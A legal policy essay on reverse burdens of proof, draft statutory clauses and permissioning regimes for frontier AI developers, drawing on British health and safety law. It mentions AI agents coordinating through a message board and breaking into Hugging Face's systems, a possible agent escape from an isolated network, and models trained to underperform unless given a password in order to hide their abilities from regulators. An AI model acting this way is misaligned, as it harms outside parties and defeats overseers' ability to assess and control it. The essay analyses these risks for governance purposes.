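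Mooney (2010), in *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010*, suggests that defendants who cannot meet the burden because of factors outside their control have a stronger argument that the prosecution is an abuse of process, meaning so unfair that the court should stop it. A developer might argue this if its agents had deleted the records it needed. The argument would be awkward, since the charge might be that the developer had failed to control those agents.

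The argument for convicting anyway is that somebody has to bear the burden of the uncertainty. In Benzene, Justice Marshall objected to placing it on workers, who had little power to reduce the uncertainty. A developer can do research or postpone the project. In the training example, it could have tried the penalty on a smaller model first, which would have produced useful evidence whatever the result. If even that test was not reasonably practicable, the developer could try to prove that.

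The court in EGS noted that once the prosecution has proved a risk, the accused may still argue in its defence that the accident was unforeseeable. OpenAI could make that argument more easily about the first message an agent left on Artifactory in May than about the attack in July. By July, its staff had twice seen agents using the message board, even if the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what this meant.

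## How could the duty and the burden be drafted for AI developers?

A legislature that wanted to put the British duty on AI developers could do so in three short subsections:

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> (1) A frontier AI developer must conduct its business so as to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its models do not expose any person to a risk of death, serious injury or serious damage to property or computer systems.
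>
> (2) A developer that fails to comply with subsection (1) commits an offence.
>
> (3) In proceedings for that offence, it is for the developer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

Subsection (1) follows section 3 of the 1974 Act, and subsection (3) follows section 40. Small changes to the wording would alter which companies the clause covers, what they have to do and how often they lose in court.

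### Who owes the duty, and when

Companies need to know before they start work whether they are "frontier AI developers", and they may not be able to tell if the definition is based on a model's abilities. They can tell in advance if it is based on planned spending or computing power, but that definition misses a dangerous model trained cheaply. A drafter could use both, so that the duty begins when a company plans to spend more than a set sum, or when it learns, or ought to have learned, that its model has a listed ability, such as helping people make biological weapons.

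The words "conduct its business" cover training, internal use and release without naming them. A clause limited to released models would miss the research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) identifies a similar gap in products liability, the law under which manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. It lists internal deployment, open-source release and the storage of model weights among the limits on that law's scope.

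A developer that has published its model's weights cannot switch the model off or restore a safeguard that a user has removed. Almost no further precaution is practicable by then, so the court would have to ask whether the developer should have published the weights at all. The clause does not specify whether withholding a model counts as a safeguard. In the tiger keeper's case, the High Court would not let an authority ban a practice that belonged to the "essential nature of the business", and a developer might argue that releasing models is essential to its own business. A drafter who wanted courts to consider delay or withdrawal would have to mention them in the clause.

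A customer that adapts a model may create a danger that the original developer could not foresee. The 1974 Act deals with shared work by giving each business its own duty, so the jury in Chargot could convict both the employer and the principal contractor. An AI law could likewise make each company responsible for what it controls.

### Which harms and which people

The clause mentions computer systems so that it covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. It leaves out purely financial loss and distress because a duty that covered every bad investment tip would be too broad. Ramakrishnan suggests letting people sue over economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A drafter could borrow that test for the duty, which would then cover a model that defrauded someone but not one that gave honest but poor advice.

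"Any person" includes people abroad, which matters because models can harm people anywhere. But it also focuses attention on the risk to each individual, which can be tiny even when the expected number of deaths is large. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 100 million people, each person's risk was only 1 in 80 million, and a developer could call that fanciful. If subsection (1) said "any person or the public as a whole", the prosecution could point to the expected 100 deaths a year.

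### Part of the offence, or a defence to it

In the illustrative clause, reasonable practicability limits the duty. The drafter could instead write an absolute duty and add a separate defence, as New South Wales did in 1983:

> (1) A frontier AI developer must ensure that its models do not expose any person to a risk of death, serious injury or serious damage to property or computer systems.
>
> (1A) It is a defence for the developer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

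The developer has to prove the same thing under either version, but other rules may treat the two differently. British safety regulations of 1999 prevent employers from relying on an employee's act or default as a defence. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held in R v HTM Ltd that this rule does not apply to the 1974 Act's general duties, because reasonable practicability qualifies those duties and is not a defence.

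An AI law might try to stop developers from blaming their models in the same way. If it only made a model's independent behaviour "no defence", a developer charged under the original clause could still argue that the behaviour was so unforeseeable that nothing more was reasonably practicable. The drafter would have to exclude that argument from the duty itself, or make reasonable practicability a true defence.

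Whether the accused must disprove an element of the offence or prove a separate defence can also affect whether the burden survives a human rights challenge. Defence lawyers in R v AH Ltd relied on Attorney General v Lee Kwong-Kut (1993), a Hong Kong case about an offence with three elements, one of which the accused had to disprove. According to the Court of Appeal, Lord Woolf refused to treat that element as a "special defence" and found the burden incompatible with the presumption of innocence. A separate defence looks more like the kind of exception judges accept, though a court might go beyond the layout and consider what the legislature wanted to punish.

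### How heavy a burden, and in which proceedings

Subsection (3) includes the words "on the balance of probabilities" because section 40 does not, and Green and Moody observe that section 40 isn't explicit about which burden it imposes. According to CMS, Judge Robertshaw took the burden to be only evidential in HSE v Klockner Moeller (2002), before Davies settled the point.

A drafter who agreed with Judge Robertshaw could replace subsection (3):

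> (3) If the developer produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was reasonably practicable to do more.

Under an evidential burden, the judge would decide during the trial whether the developer had produced enough evidence, and the jury would decide at the end whether the prosecution had disproved the developer's case. A developer that offered no evidence would lose the issue. The burden therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its precautions, but doesn't make it lose when the jury is left in doubt.

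A drafter could also lighten a legal burden by requiring the prosecution to name the safeguards it says the defendant left out, as the High Court of Australia did in Kirk. The developer would then have to justify only those omissions.

Both versions of subsection (3) apply only to a prosecution. If victims could sue, or a regulator could order a developer to stop work, the clause would not determine who had to prove what in those cases. American courts look first at the statute and, if it does not assign the burden of proof, start from the rule that "plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims". JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005) quotes this from Schaffer v. Weast, in which the Supreme Court placed the burden on parents who had challenged a special education programme. Replacing "in proceedings for that offence" with "in any proceedings under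 this Act" would move the burden in civil and administrative cases too.

Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change to civil cases. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be enough. The legal burden of proof would stay with the plaintiff, because the jury could still decide for the developer, but a developer that offered no evidence would risk losing.

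### Which costs count

The illustrative clause does not mention gross disproportion, so developers could revive the argument from Quantum v Baker that the word "gross" has no place in the test. A fourth subsection would prevent this:

> (4) A safeguard is reasonably practicable unless its cost in money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The drafter could go further and fix the disproportion factor, for instance at 10 for any risk to more than 100 people. Courts would then have a definite rule, but they would have to apply it to very uncertain estimates.

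Subsection (4) also leaves open whose costs count. Suppose a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses costs the developer £1 million and also slows down vaccine research. If the court ignores the delay to research, the law may require a filter that does more harm than good. If the court counts it, every developer will have an incentive to exaggerate how much medicine depends on its product. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. One compromise would be to count losses to the public if the developer can prove them, but not the developer's loss of customers to a competitor, since the competitor gains those customers.

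### Codes of practice

A code of practice can tell developers what a general duty means in detail, and a presumption can give the code legal force. Section 17 of the 1974 Act presumes a breach when an employer departs from an approved code. An AI version might read:

> (5) If a developer did not follow a relevant part of the code of practice, the court must treat it as having breached subsection (1), unless the developer proves that it complied in another way.

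Suppose one precaution in the code was to give each test agent its own login credential. Before the July attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for Artifactory. A prosecutor who proved this would not need an expert to show that separate credentials were practicable. OpenAI would have to prove that some other measure had satisfied the duty, which is a much more definite task than responding to every safeguard anyone could think of. For precautions in the code, subsection (5) would achieve much of what a general reverse burden would, and it would treat the developer more fairly.

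The opposite presumption protects companies that follow the code:

> (5) A developer that followed the code of practice complied with subsection (1), unless the prosecution proves otherwise.

Developers would welcome the certainty. But if the code fell behind the technology, a developer could follow it while ignoring a danger its own staff had found, and the prosecution would have to prove the code was inadequate.

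Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give reasons to be careful about this kind of protection. They accept that specific rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but warn that they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that frontier AI law begin mostly with broad principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and probably add more rules over time, because the risks are still poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They acknowledge that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

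The illustrative clause is the kind of broad principle they have in mind. By their reasoning, a legislature could fairly safely presume, starting with the first code, that a developer who departs from the code has breached the duty, because a developer with a better method can prove it. The legislature should not presume that following the code satisfies the duty until there is evidence that the code can be kept up to date.

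### A fixed limit above the duty

The duty on its own might allow a very dangerous model if every remaining safeguard cost too much. A drafter could prevent this with a risk threshold:

> (6) A developer must not train, use or release a model if the yearly probability that it will cause a disaster killing 1,000 or more people exceeds 1 in 10,000.

A burden copied from section 40 would not apply to this subsection, because section 40 covers only duties limited by what is practicable. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was above the limit. If the best estimate was 1 in 5,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten, the prosecution would almost certainly fail. The developer would have to prove its case under the flexible duty but could largely ignore the absolute limit, even though the limit concerns the worst risks.

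The statute could expressly place the burden of proof on the developer, or it could prohibit something easier to prove. For example, it could prohibit releasing a model without a written assessment, accepted by an independent reviewer, concluding that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The prosecution would then need to prove only that no such assessment existed. This would resemble a licensing scheme, with the reviewer in place of the regulator.

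### Records

A developer that bears the burden of proof will want to keep evidence that helps it. The law has to make it keep the rest:

> (7) A developer must test its models for the risks in subsection (1). It must record the results, every safeguard it rejected and its reasons at the time, and keep these records for ten years.

The duty to test is needed because a developer can't record what it never looked for. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating risks, but he doubts that any change to the liability rules could solve the problem. He thinks government bodies or credibly neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

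Failing to keep records could be a separate offence with the ordinary burden of proof, since it is fairly easy to prove that a document is missing. The law could also presume that a rejected safeguard was reasonably practicable if the developer kept no record of why it rejected it. This would shift the burden only to developers that caused the gap in the evidence, so even a legislature that dislikes reverse burdens might accept it.

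### One case under every version

Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's computers. The court accepts that the developer exposed that company to a risk. The only dispute is whether the developer should also have monitored its agents' written reasoning during research tests. After hearing all the evidence, the court thinks there is a probability *p* that this safeguard was reasonably practicable.

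If the developer bears the legal burden, it must persuade the court that the safeguard was probably not practicable. It therefore loses when *p*, the probability that the safeguard was practicable, is 0.5 or more. In an ordinary prosecution, the jury must be sure that the safeguard was practicable. The law does not define "sure" as a number, but 0.95 is a plausible threshold. The developer would then lose only when *p* is at least 0.95. The same threshold applies if the developer bears an evidential burden and has raised the issue. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant wins when *p* is greater than 0.5.

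| Version of the law | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, legal burden on the developer | Developer wins | Developer loses | Developer loses | Developer loses |
| Prosecution, evidential burden on the developer | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer loses |
| Ordinary prosecution | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer loses |
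| Civil claim, legal burden on the developer | Developer wins | Developer loses | Developer loses | Developer loses |
| Civil claim, legal burden on the claimant | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer loses | Developer loses |

In criminal trials, who bears the legal burden changes the verdict for every value of *p*, the probability that the developer could reasonably have done more, from 0.5 up to 0.95. If 100 developers were tried on evidence that put *p* at 0.7, a court would convict all 100 under the reverse burden, about 30 of them wrongly, and acquit all 100 under the ordinary burden, about 70 of them wrongly. Under the reverse burden, prosecutors might also bring cases at 0.7 that they would otherwise drop.

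In civil claims, the burden of proof changes the result only when *p* is exactly 0.5. The US Supreme Court made the same point in 2021 in Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System, a securities-fraud case in which the defendant had to prove that its statements had not affected its share price. The Court said this burden would "have bite only when the court finds the evidence in equipoise", which it thought should rarely happen (quoted in the blog Federal Tax Procedure, 2021).

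The burden of proof might decide AI cases more often than securities cases. Both sides in a securities case can give their experts the same share prices, but in an AI case, perhaps nobody has tried the disputed safeguard on a comparable model, or the developer has deleted the logs. With no useful evidence either way, whoever bears the burden loses. If the developer was the only one who could have tested the safeguard, putting the burden on the developer means it can't win just because it never ran the test.

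The required disproportion can matter as much as the burden. Suppose experts agree only that the safeguard's cost is between 1 and 6 times its benefit, and the court treats every value in that range as equally likely. The safeguard is reasonably practicable if the true ratio is no higher than the disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the probability *p* that it is reasonably practicable is (3 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.4, and the developer wins even if it bears the legal burden. A factor of 5 raises *p* to 0.8, and the result of a prosecution then depends on who bears the burden. With a factor of 10, *p* is 1, and the developer loses whoever bears the burden.

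A reverse burden matters most in criminal cases where the evidence suggests that the developer could have done more but leaves a reasonable doubt. In civil and administrative cases, it matters mainly when evidence is missing. It makes no difference to a developer that was plainly reckless, or to one that can easily show that it did enough.

### The limits under Article 6(2)

As Davies showed, the European Convention on Human Rights allows some reverse burdens. According to *Presumption of innocence* (2025), a guide by the European Court of Human Rights' registry that doesn't bind the court's judges, a state may move the burden to the accused once the prosecution has made a prima facie case, one strong enough to call for an answer. Presumptions must stay within "reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The prosecution must tell the accused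 what case it will make, and courts must not impose an "unattainable burden of proof".

The illustrative clause meets the first condition because the developer has nothing to prove until the prosecution has proved a risk. Requiring the prosecution to name the safeguards it says the developer should have used would help give the developer notice of the case it must answer. The developer's best argument would be that the burden is impossible to meet when the dispute depends on an unsolved scientific question. That argument would not hold if the developer could have run a small test first or waited.

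Calling a penalty "administrative" would not necessarily avoid these rules. The guide's cases on the burden of proof include Janosevic v Sweden (2002), which concerned surcharges imposed by the tax authorities. Courts might well treat a large fine from an AI regulator the same way.

British judges have also rewritten burdens that went too far. In 2004 the House of Lords decided two cases together and reached opposite results (LCCSA, *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002*, 2004). A motorist accused of being drunk in charge of a vehicle had to prove that he was unlikely to drive it, and the Lords accepted this as a legal burden. But they reduced a burden in the Terrorism Act 2000 to an evidential one. That Act defined the offence of belonging to a banned organisation so broadly that it could cover someone who had joined before the ban.

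Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that the Lords thought the motorist's knowledge made him much better placed than the prosecution to prove whether he was likely to drive. A developer is similarly well placed to prove what a safeguard would have cost, but not whether an untried one would have worked. A cautious drafter could therefore put a legal burden on the developer for cost and only an evidential burden for effectiveness. Jurors would find this split awkward, however, because reasonable practicability requires them to weigh cost and effectiveness together.

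The terrorism case is a warning against broad offences. A clause covering every organisation with a capable model, including those that did not know what it could do, would be harder to defend than one limited to companies that chose to build such models and could investigate them.

A legislature that regulated AI now could explain why it thought the burden necessary, which would give the new law an advantage over the 1974 Act. The defence in R v AH Ltd argued that Parliament had probably not considered Article 6(2) when it passed section 40 of that Act. But the defence also argued that the Lords had since disapproved of judges paying "due regard" to Parliament's choice of burden, as the court had in Davies. If that is right, the explanation would help only as far as its reasons were convincing.

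### The limits under US due process

In the United States, the clause's constitutionality could depend on whether it sets out an element of the offence or a defence. Due process requires the prosecution to prove "every fact necessary to constitute the crime" beyond reasonable doubt, a rule the Supreme Court quoted in Patterson v. New York (1977, excerpted on FindLaw).

Two years earlier, in Mullaney v. Wilbur, the Court had found a murder law unconstitutional. Chan Robles' *Proof, Burden of Proof, and Presumptions* explains that the law made malice an element of the offence, allowed the jury to presume it from the other elements and then required the accused to prove its absence. Under the New York law in Patterson, the prosecution had to prove that the accused had intended to kill and had caused a death. The accused could then reduce the offence to a lesser one by proving extreme emotional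 disturbance. According to the summary in the U.S. Reports, the Court upheld this burden because the defence did not negate any fact that the prosecution had to prove.

The illustrative clause looks more like the law in Mullaney. A developer commits the offence only by failing to do what is reasonably practicable, so practicability appears to be an element of the offence, and subsection (3) requires the developer to disprove it. The version with an absolute duty and a separate defence is closer to Patterson, because the prosecution would prove that the developer had exposed people to a risk, and the developer would prove its excuse.

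The two stages could still overlap, since evidence that a developer had excellent safeguards may also suggest that there was no real risk. In Martin v. Ohio, a later case summarised by Justia, the Supreme Court let Ohio make an accused person prove self-defence even though the same evidence might cast doubt on an element of the crime. It found that the instructions, read as a whole, did not stop the jury from considering that evidence when deciding whether the state had proved its case. The judge in an AI trial would likewise need to leave the jury free to consider evidence of safeguards when deciding whether the prosecution had proved a real risk.

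Moving the words into a defence may not be enough. In Patterson, the Court assumed that the state could punish the crime severely even if it offered no defence, as New York could for intentional killing. It is less obvious that a legislature could imprison a developer's managers merely because the company's model had exposed someone to a risk that nobody could practicably have reduced. Fining the company would be easier to justify.

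Congress would have more freedom to reverse the burden in civil proceedings. The court in Schaffer recognised exceptions to the rule that plaintiffs bear the burden, and a statute can expressly create one. But reversing the burden in civil cases would change few results unless the developer had failed to produce or keep the evidence.

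## Should developers need permission first, or answer for breaches afterwards?

A law can make missing evidence count against developers without mentioning the burden of proof, by forbidding them to start until a regulator is satisfied that they have the risk under control. This is called a permissioning regime.

Most British employers do not need a regulator's permission before they start work. A factory owner can install a dangerous machine and switch it on without approval, though inspectors or a court may question its safeguards later. Britain requires permission in a few industries where a single accident could kill many people. Companies in those industries have the same duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP), but they must explain how they will meet it before they begin.

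### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. The platform's permit system, which was meant to stop people from using equipment under repair, had failed.

Punishment had already failed to fix that system. Four months before the disaster, the operator, Occidental, had pleaded guilty to safety offences over a worker's death on the same platform, to which poor use of permits had also contributed. A government inspector who visited in June 1988 did not discover how badly the permits were working. Prosecutors never charged anyone over the disaster.

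Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He found that official inspections had been superficial and that detailed rules about equipment had not made companies examine the dangers of their own operations. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that HSE take over regulation from the Department of Energy, which had also been promoting oil production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get a safety case accepted, so North Sea production could continue in the meantime.

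An operator must now normally submit its safety case at least six months before production starts. It must show that it has identified everything that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen controls that satisfy the law, which usually means reducing the risks until they are ALARP. It must also show that its management can keep those controls working. The platform may not operate until the regulator, which now combines HSE with an environmental body, accepts the case.

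Acceptance of a safety case means the regulator thinks the operator's approach can control the risks if the operator follows it. It does not certify that the platform is safe or that every calculation is right. The operator must follow its safety case and review it at least every five years, and prosecutors can still charge the operator if it could reasonably have done more.

### Chemical sites and nuclear reactors

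Operators of sites that store or process very large amounts of dangerous chemicals submit a similar document, called a safety report. They have to show that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their effects, a requirement British regulators interpret through ALARP. The operator of a new site must wait for the regulators' conclusions before construction and again before operation. The regulators give these conclusions without formally accepting or approving the report, but they must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

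Some sites at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, came under these rules. In December 2005 a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Five companies had to pay about £9.5 million in fines and prosecution costs. Examining a safety report in advance had not ensured that a switch would work years later, and the regulators' conclusions did not protect the companies from prosecution.

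Nuclear operators need permission more often. Nobody may build or run a reactor in Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The applicant submits evidence about the site, its organisation and the safety of what it plans to build. The regulator decides whether the applicant is fit to hold a licence, which comes with 36 standard conditions. These let the regulator set points at which the company must stop and get further permission, such as before construction or before restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown.

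A licence therefore lets a particular company proceed under continuing supervision. It does not approve everything that later happens on the site, and the company remains responsible for safety.

### How permission shifts the burden

Suppose a developer wants to test a powerful AI agent in an isolated computer network. Half the experts think the network will contain the agent, and the other half think it could escape without another barrier.

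If the developer is prosecuted afterwards, that disagreement should lead to an acquittal under ordinary rules but could lead to a conviction under a rule like section 40. Under a permissioning regime, the test does not start because the regulator is not satisfied. The developer loses time, but it can end the delay by adding the barrier or producing better evidence, perhaps from a test with a weaker agent.

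Requiring permission first also avoids much of the difficulty over the presumption of innocence, because refusing permission doesn't convict anyone. If a developer goes ahead without permission, the prosecution can bear the whole burden of proof, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

How far the burden of proof shifts to the operator depends on what the regulator has to decide. An offshore operator cannot start until the regulator accepts its safety case, so unresolved doubt counts against the operator. A chemical regulator is required to prohibit operation only if it finds a serious deficiency, so a site may be able to operate even if its safety report leaves doubts.

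It also matters what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI approval regime, recounts that the first American drug approval law, from 1938, gave the FDA only 60 days to block a new drug. If a regulator has to object before a deadline, the applicant benefits when the regulator is slow or understaffed.

### An approval process for AI models

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve the model's training and, separately, its deployment.

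Before training, the developer would submit a full description of the model, its training data and schedule, and the security of the data centres. It would also predict the model's performance at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. Officials and independent experts would check whether the predictions were reasonable and whether the safety measures could handle a model somewhat more capable than expected.

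The regulator would then compare the model with the predictions during training. If the model improved much faster than the developer had forecast, the regulator could demand stronger security or stop the training. The developer would therefore have a reason to forecast carefully, because too low a forecast could lead to a pause and too high a one would mean paying for unnecessary precautions.

While the model trained, the regulator and the developer would also draw up a list of requirements for deployment and a plan for testing each one. The developer would run the tests after training and argue that the model met every requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model and could repeat a sample of the tests without telling the developer which ones. Its approval would specify where and how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal. Inspections and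 further tests would continue after release, and the regulator could withdraw the approval.

The first approval point is meant to address dangers that arise before release. Someone could steal a newly trained model, or its developer could use it internally. A regime that controlled only sales would apply too late to address either danger.

The harder problem is deciding what to require. Aviation rules can be very exact, such as one that requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Regulators add extra conditions for new designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a list of requirements that would establish that a frontier model is safe, and describes this as perhaps the greatest threat to its proposal. It mentions ALARP, combined with an upper limit on risk, as one way to regulate without precise risk figures.

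### A principles-based regulator

Schuett and colleagues would give the regulator more room for judgement. They favour broad principles at first, under which a developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. They suggest some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. They say this approach "shifts the burden to identify and develop adequate safety practices" to companies, because companies have most of the expertise.

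A duty to submit a safety case puts a different burden on the developer from the one in section 40. The developer has to work out what would make its system safe, but the duty doesn't by itself stop it from deploying the system when the regulator finds the case unconvincing. A legislature that wanted doubt to delay deployment would also have to require the regulator's acceptance before deployment.

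*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends that the UK set up a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Until then, the UK had mostly asked existing regulators to deal with AI where people used it, and had not regulated the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap but had not done so by July 2025. Anderljung worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent support for the approach.

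A principles-based regulator could enforce its principles by inspecting developers and punishing those that fell short, as HSE does in factories, or by refusing to let them proceed, as HSE does offshore. If it could refuse, thezvi's objection to the undefined pass mark in the 2024 bill would also apply.

### The claim that the US already blocks releases

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claimed in August 2026 that the United States already has something like a permission requirement. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

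ARI cites no evidence for the claim and does not name any model affected, or any order or law that officials used. It makes the claim while arguing for its own plan, which it presents as a replacement for improvised intervention. The claim is therefore an allegation, and ARI does not make clear whether officials have prohibited releases or only persuaded companies to wait.

If officials are delaying models under unpublished criteria, developers are in a worse position than a British offshore oil company, which knows what its safety case must show and who will decide. A developer can't tell what evidence would end the delay, and a court would have no clear test for judging the refusal. Officials could also approve a dangerous model for political reasons without anyone being able to show that they had broken a rule.

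### Could a regulator keep up?

British permissioning is slow by the standards of the AI industry. The offshore regulator normally gets at least six months for a review, and official assessment of a new reactor design has usually taken four to five years. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. They now release new models much more often, so a regulator that took this long could approve a model after its successor was ready.

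Delay is an expensive precaution. If a model would earn £200 million a month, a six-month review postpones £1.2 billion of revenue. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, that equals the value of preventing 530 deaths. With a disproportion factor of 10, SFAIRP could require a delay of that cost only if the delay was expected to save at least 53 lives. This calculation overstates the loss if the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing. A permissioning regime can impose the delay without anyone comparing its costs and benefits.

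To save time, *Certified Safe* would plan the deployment tests during training. Most tests on a model also take far less time than a clinical trial. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved many more drugs. But even 11 months would be long for AI, and it counts delay among the problems it has not solved.

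Another method comes from nuclear licensing, where a licensee sorts changes to its plant by how much they could affect safety and the regulator concentrates on the most serious. An AI developer could similarly decide on routine updates itself and seek permission before greatly increasing a model's abilities or letting the model control new systems. The developer would have an incentive to call a major change routine, so inspectors would need to check how it sorted its changes.

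### Expertise and capture

A regulator that must approve a model needs people who understand it. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to *Certified Safe*, and companies can pay them much more.

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would not have to handle thousands of applications. It would also have the advantage of seeing confidential results from all of these companies. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators are better at judging safety practices than at specifying them. This seems right for familiar matters such as access controls, but less convincing for a new training method that only its inventors understand.

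Enforcing the duty afterwards still requires experts, because inspectors and prosecutors must understand the same systems. But they can concentrate on the worst cases, whereas a regulator that grants permission in advance must decide every application, including ones it does not understand well.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to depend on the companies it supervises for money, information or future jobs. Fees from companies supply slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

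Aviation shows how capture and concealment can defeat an approval regime. *Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by citing American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after Boeing concealed what it knew about an unsafe system and persuaded the agency to relax a requirement. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge.

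AI developers could hide more than Boeing did. Researchers have trained models to perform badly unless they receive a password, so a company could make a model look weak to a regulator and use its full abilities in secret. Volkswagen similarly installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during official tests. An employee eventually told regulators. Under either approach, an AI regulator would need to protect and perhaps reward employees who report such deception.

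A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe. A regulator that only checks whether a safety case is complete gives the public false confidence.

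### Developers and models outside the regulator's reach

A country can refuse to let a foreign developer sell a model to its residents, but it cannot easily stop that company from training the model abroad. Refusal gives a country more leverage if its market is large. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. If the UK alone required permission, some companies might release their models there later, or not at all.

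Punishing foreign companies afterwards may be harder still. A British court can fine a company with no British staff or property, but it may have trouble collecting the money. Requiring permission gives the regulator leverage before the company enters the market. Neither method works well once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can download them.

Choosing which models to cover creates a similar gap at home. When *Certified Safe* appeared, training a model with the abilities its threshold implied cost more than $150 million, and the paper cites a projection that this would fall to $1 million by 2028. A regulator would soon have too many applicants unless it raised the threshold, which would let dangerous models escape review. A general safety duty avoids this problem because it can cover small developers without requiring a regulator to examine each one in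 advance.

### When punishment comes too late

The case for requiring permission first is strongest when nobody could repair the harm or pay for it. *Certified Safe* cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument that some AI disasters could cost more than the responsible company owns. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets.

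Take a developer worth £50 billion whose model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. A £20 million safeguard would halve the chance for one year. For society, the expected saving is:

£1 trillion × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = £50 million

The safeguard is clearly worth buying. But the developer can lose at most £50 billion, so its own expected saving is £2.5 million. If it worries only about paying damages, it will leave the safeguard out.

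The British duty partly solves this problem, because a company commits an offence by exposing people to the risk, whether or not a disaster follows. The safeguard would leave this developer £17.5 million worse off, so if inspectors had a 10% chance of catching the omission and securing a conviction, a fine of more than £175 million would make the safeguard worth buying. The developer could afford that fine. Insolvency is therefore a stronger argument against relying on compensation than against the British duty, provided that inspectors can find the breach in time.

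*Certified Safe* also argues that liability gives companies little reason to invent better safeguards, because a court is unlikely to penalise a firm that followed industry practice. This too is less true of SFAIRP, because a practice the whole industry shares may still fall short of the duty.

Even so, inspection followed by prosecution takes time, and a dangerous model might cause irreversible harm within days. A permissioning regime can prevent that harm, but only if the regulator recognises the danger. If neither the developer nor the regulator understands the model, the regulator must either refuse it without good evidence of danger or risk approving a dangerous model.

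A regulator could require AI developers to hold insurance or other financial security before they train or release a model. British nuclear operators must hold such cover for claims after an accident, up to a legal limit, and they are liable even if they were not at fault. Similar cover for AI would help to compensate victims of a moderate disaster, though no insurer could cover unlimited losses.

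### Combining permission and punishment

Britain already combines the two methods in hazardous industries, where an accepted safety case does not excuse a later breach. ARI proposes a different combination for American developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations.

The government would set minimum standards for the developers' published safety frameworks and send in examiners, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. A developer would not need approval for every model, but in an emergency senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

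The government bears the burden of proof on that point, so the emergency power would be weakest against a danger that experts dispute. But ARI also wants each developer's framework to state when the developer must stop. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. Doubt would then delay the project, as it does offshore, even though the developer had not needed permission to begin. The rule's effect would depend on who could raise a dispute, since letting any critic do so could stop every project.

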